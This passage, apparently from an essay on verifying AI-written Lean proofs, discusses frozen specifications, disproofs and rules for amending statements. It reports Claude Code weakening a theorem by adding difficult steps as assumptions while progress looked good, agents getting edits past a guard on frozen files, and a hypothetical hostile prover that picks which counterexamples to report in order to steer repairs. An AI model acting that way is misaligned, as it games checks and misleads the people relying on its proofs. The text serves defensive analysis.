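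In the leaderboard described in Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, solvers write only in their own files, and a fixed bridge file connects their theorem to the trusted one. Proofs can use several large outside libraries that the statements cannot import, though some statements do import Tau Ceti, the AI-written library. Every statement has a revision number, which the submission service looks up itself instead of taking it from the solver. Each result records the exact version of the benchmark.

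The leaderboard supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. An automatic test checks that every statement compiles under both, but not that it means the same thing under both. A library update can change what a statement means, so an asker relying on a frozen statement for years should freeze the library version too.

Philipp's project instead tries to prevent the edits. A person checks whether each specification expresses the intent, and AI agents search for counterexamples to it. After that, a guard in the coding agents' working environment blocks them from changing the specification. When Philipp tested this guard with deliberate attacks, some edits to frozen files got through at first. He closed those gaps, but the guard still runs under the same user account as the agents, and he does not claim that it would stop an agent determined to disable it. An asker can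 avoid much of this difficulty by keeping her own copy of the statement where the prover cannot reach it. The prover's edits to its copy then don't matter, because the final comparison uses hers.

The review before the freeze caught more serious problems. One specification, which defines the meaning of a language used inside a verification tool, failed four of its six reviews. In the fourth, a reviewer built an example for which the system certified a false proof. The project's validation program had reported complete success every time. The reviewers were AI agents working separately from the authors, though almost all of them ran the same model, so they may have shared some misreadings.

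Philipp also found a solver that accidentally gave proofs for the wrong problem. Users of Sundance, a program that looks for contradictions in a list of assumptions, can withdraw an assumption and go on. Sundance ignored the withdrawals, so it could report a contradiction that depended on a withdrawn assumption and supply a proof of it. Philipp's verified checker accepted this proof because it was valid for the list that still included the withdrawn assumption. His remedy resembles Comparator's. A trusted program reads the original problem, and the proof has to match that reading.

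### Faults that the prover finds

A frozen statement may be wrong, and the prover is often well placed to discover this. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes a ten-day project on the equations for a charged plasma. The main theorem is that a plasma in a steady state has the same density and temperature everywhere, no electric field, and a constant magnetic field. Claude Code wrote the Lean files and broke the proof into small steps, and Ilin's scripts sent 220 submissions to Aristotle. Aristotle proved 111 of them, disproved 28, and left gaps in 66. The other 15 failed or never started.

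The 28 false statements were intermediate steps, not the main theorem. Some lacked a technical assumption, and others claimed estimates that are false for the forces between charged particles. Ilin considers the disproofs arguably more valuable than the proofs because they exposed mistakes early. Aristotle typically took 9 minutes to prove a statement and 29 minutes to disprove one. When it could do neither, it typically ran for 5.6 hours before stopping.

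An asker can accept a disproof even from a hostile prover. A disproof is a proof of the negation, which is the frozen statement with "not" in front, so the prover does not choose its wording. She can prepare a challenge file for the negation at the start and check a disproof just as she would a proof.

She cannot accept the prover's suggested repair in the same way. After disproving the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, the prover might recommend requiring a, b and c to be odd. This rules out the counterexample that uses zeros, because zero is even. But it also makes the theorem trivial, because powers of odd numbers are odd, and two odd numbers can't add up to a third. The right repair was to require positive numbers. The disproof is valid whichever repair the prover recommends, so it is no evidence for one over the other. The new statement therefore needs review by someone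 independent of the prover, just as the first one did.

Disproofs also can't expose a statement that is true but claims less than intended. Ilin's main theorem had this fault. After he announced the project, Sébastien Gouëzel, a maintainer of Mathlib, checked one line of the theorem and found an error. Ilin had meant to assume that certain functions are infinitely differentiable, but in Mathlib the line required them to be analytic, a stronger condition, so the theorem covered fewer cases than he intended. Neither he nor the AI tools had noticed the error in ten days, and Gouëzel wondered how many more there were.

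When a formal statement is weak, a prover can sometimes show this with a checkable proof, for example by deriving a contradiction from the assumptions. An honest prover might report the contradiction, but a hostile one would use it to prove the theorem without mentioning it. The asker should therefore look for such faults before the prover starts. Ilin added a proof that the theorem's assumptions can all hold at once, on the advice of Gouëzel and other experts.

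### How repeated changes restore the prover's influence

Suppose the company's program leaks records only in expired sessions, and a hostile prover is trying to convince the company that the program is safe. The frozen statement counts support staff as customers, so the prover reports a run in which a support worker opens a customer's record. The engineer rightly excludes support staff. Next the prover reports a run in which a married couple share an account, and she excludes shared accounts. Then it reports a harmless oddity in an expired session, where the program briefly shows a customer's old name to the new owner of that customer's email address. The engineer decides that expired sessions are a special case and excludes them too. The prover can now prove the statement without having shown her the leak.

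Every counterexample was real, and a checker could confirm each one. The prover gained influence by choosing which to report. It also benefited from disproofs' tendency to weaken a statement, since people usually fix a false claim by adding an exception. If a reviewer lets through one bad change in 20, a prover that can request 20 bad changes has about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.95²⁰). A prover with unlimited requests is close to writing the statement itself.

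Ilin's project shows that small changes can add up to a large one even when the AI isn't hostile. When Claude Code met a difficult step, it tended to add the step to the main theorem as an assumption instead of proving it. The project began on March 1, and by March 4 the theorem had 42 assumptions. Each version compiled and the count of unfinished proofs stayed low, so the work seemed to be going well by the usual measures. Ilin repeatedly told the agent to stop, and wrote into its instructions that an honest gap is better than an unnecessary assumption. The final theorem has 12 assumptions. The agent could edit the statement directly, so this is only indirect evidence about a prover that has to ask before changing it. But it suggests that a reviewer who looks at one small change at a time could end up approving a much weaker theorem.

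A few rules limit the damage:

1. The prover may return a proof, a disproof or nothing. A complaint without a disproof changes nothing.
2. The formalizer writes the repair without seeing what the prover would prefer.
3. An independent reviewer compares the new statement with the original question and with the first frozen version, as well as with the previous one.
4. The new statement gets a new number, and proofs of the old one no longer count.
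5. The asker decides at the start how many changes she will allow.

The first rule is similar to Philipp's, under which an agent may report a conflict with evidence but may not resolve it. It is strict, because a prover may be stuck on a badly written statement. But an unfinished proof, as in Aristotle's 66 unfinished submissions, looks the same whether the statement is false or merely hard. If the asker could change a statement just because the prover failed, they would be selecting statements by whether the prover can prove them.

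The second rule leaves the prover some influence, because the formalizer has to see a counterexample to learn what went wrong. She can reduce that influence by having a separate program search for other counterexamples, such as the smallest ones. In the company's case, this search might have found the leak before the engineer excluded expired sessions.

Automatic tests can support the reviewer in the third rule. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes several that every change must pass before a person sees it. One requires an example that meets the assumptions, so that the specification cannot be vacuous. Another plants bugs in the program and requires the proof to fail each time. A separate AI agent also writes test cases from the English description, and the specification has to imply them. The reviewer then sees only the changes to the specification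 and the definitions it shares with other parts of the program. Hickey has not measured how many bad changes this design would stop. Planting bugs would help with the engineer's third change, because the proof would still pass with a bug that leaks records only in expired sessions.

### Linking another formulation to the frozen statement

A prover may have good reasons to prefer a different formulation, particularly in new mathematics. It can prove its own version, G, as long as it also proves that G implies the frozen statement, F. Together these form a proof of F, so Comparator needs no special feature for this and nobody has to read G.

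An implication between the prover's definition and the asker's has to run in the right direction for the theorem. In the prime example, the prover replaced "prime" with "at least 2". It can easily prove that the asker's definition implies its own, because every prime is at least 2. But the asker wants large numbers that are prime in her sense, so the prover's definition would have to imply hers. For the theorem that every prime above 2 is odd, her definition would have to imply the prover's, because a fact about all numbers that meet the prover's definition carries over to her primes only if they meet that definition too. The safest course is to require a proof of the frozen statement as a whole and ignore links between individual definitions.

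*Global Product Intersection Sets in Semigroups* (van Doorn, Monticone and Tang, 2026) reports a real case. A semigroup is a set with a multiplication in which the grouping of factors doesn't matter. Given a shrinking sequence of subsets, one can take the elements common to all of them and form every product of h of those elements, or form every product of h elements within each subset and then take the products common to all the results. Nathanson had asked which sets of numbers can be the set of all h for which the two methods give the same result. Aristotle found that the answer is every set of positive whole numbers that contains 1.

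The question concerned "asymptotically strictly decreasing" sequences, a term the prompt did not define. Nathanson's definition requires that the subsets never grow and that they keep shrinking forever, though some consecutive subsets may be equal. Aristotle used a stronger definition, which allows fewer sequences. On its face, this change could make a result unfaithful.

The two definitions lead to the same answer. Nathanson's definition allows every sequence that Aristotle's does, so it produces at least the same sets of exponents. Aristotle had already produced every set that contains 1, and no sequence can produce a set without 1, because the two methods are identical for h = 1. The Lean code contains a proof that the answers agree, so a reader only has to check that the Lean version of Nathanson's definition is faithful, without deciding whether Aristotle's definition was reasonable.

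The link protects the frozen statement, F, but doesn't assure the asker that the prover's own version, G, is right. As with the automatic tests of equivalence, a strong prover could link almost any true statement to F by proving F separately. This is harmless if the asker relies only on F, but it would mislead her if she took the link as a sign that G means the same as F and then relied on G.

Links can also help when a proof arrives without a frozen statement. Rute expects such proofs to be common, and expects many challenge files to contain mistakes. When a theorem is easy enough to state, he suggests that someone write the statement again without looking at the AI's version, then use the AI's proof to prove the new statement. This will usually fail if the AI's version was too weak.

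Some amendments can be accepted solely on a formal proof that the new statement implies the old one. When Ilin corrected the smoothness condition, the new theorem assumed less than the old one and therefore implied it, which a checker could have confirmed. A repair after a disproof cannot be accepted this way, because the old statement is false and a true statement cannot imply a false one. Someone has to read the new statement and judge it.
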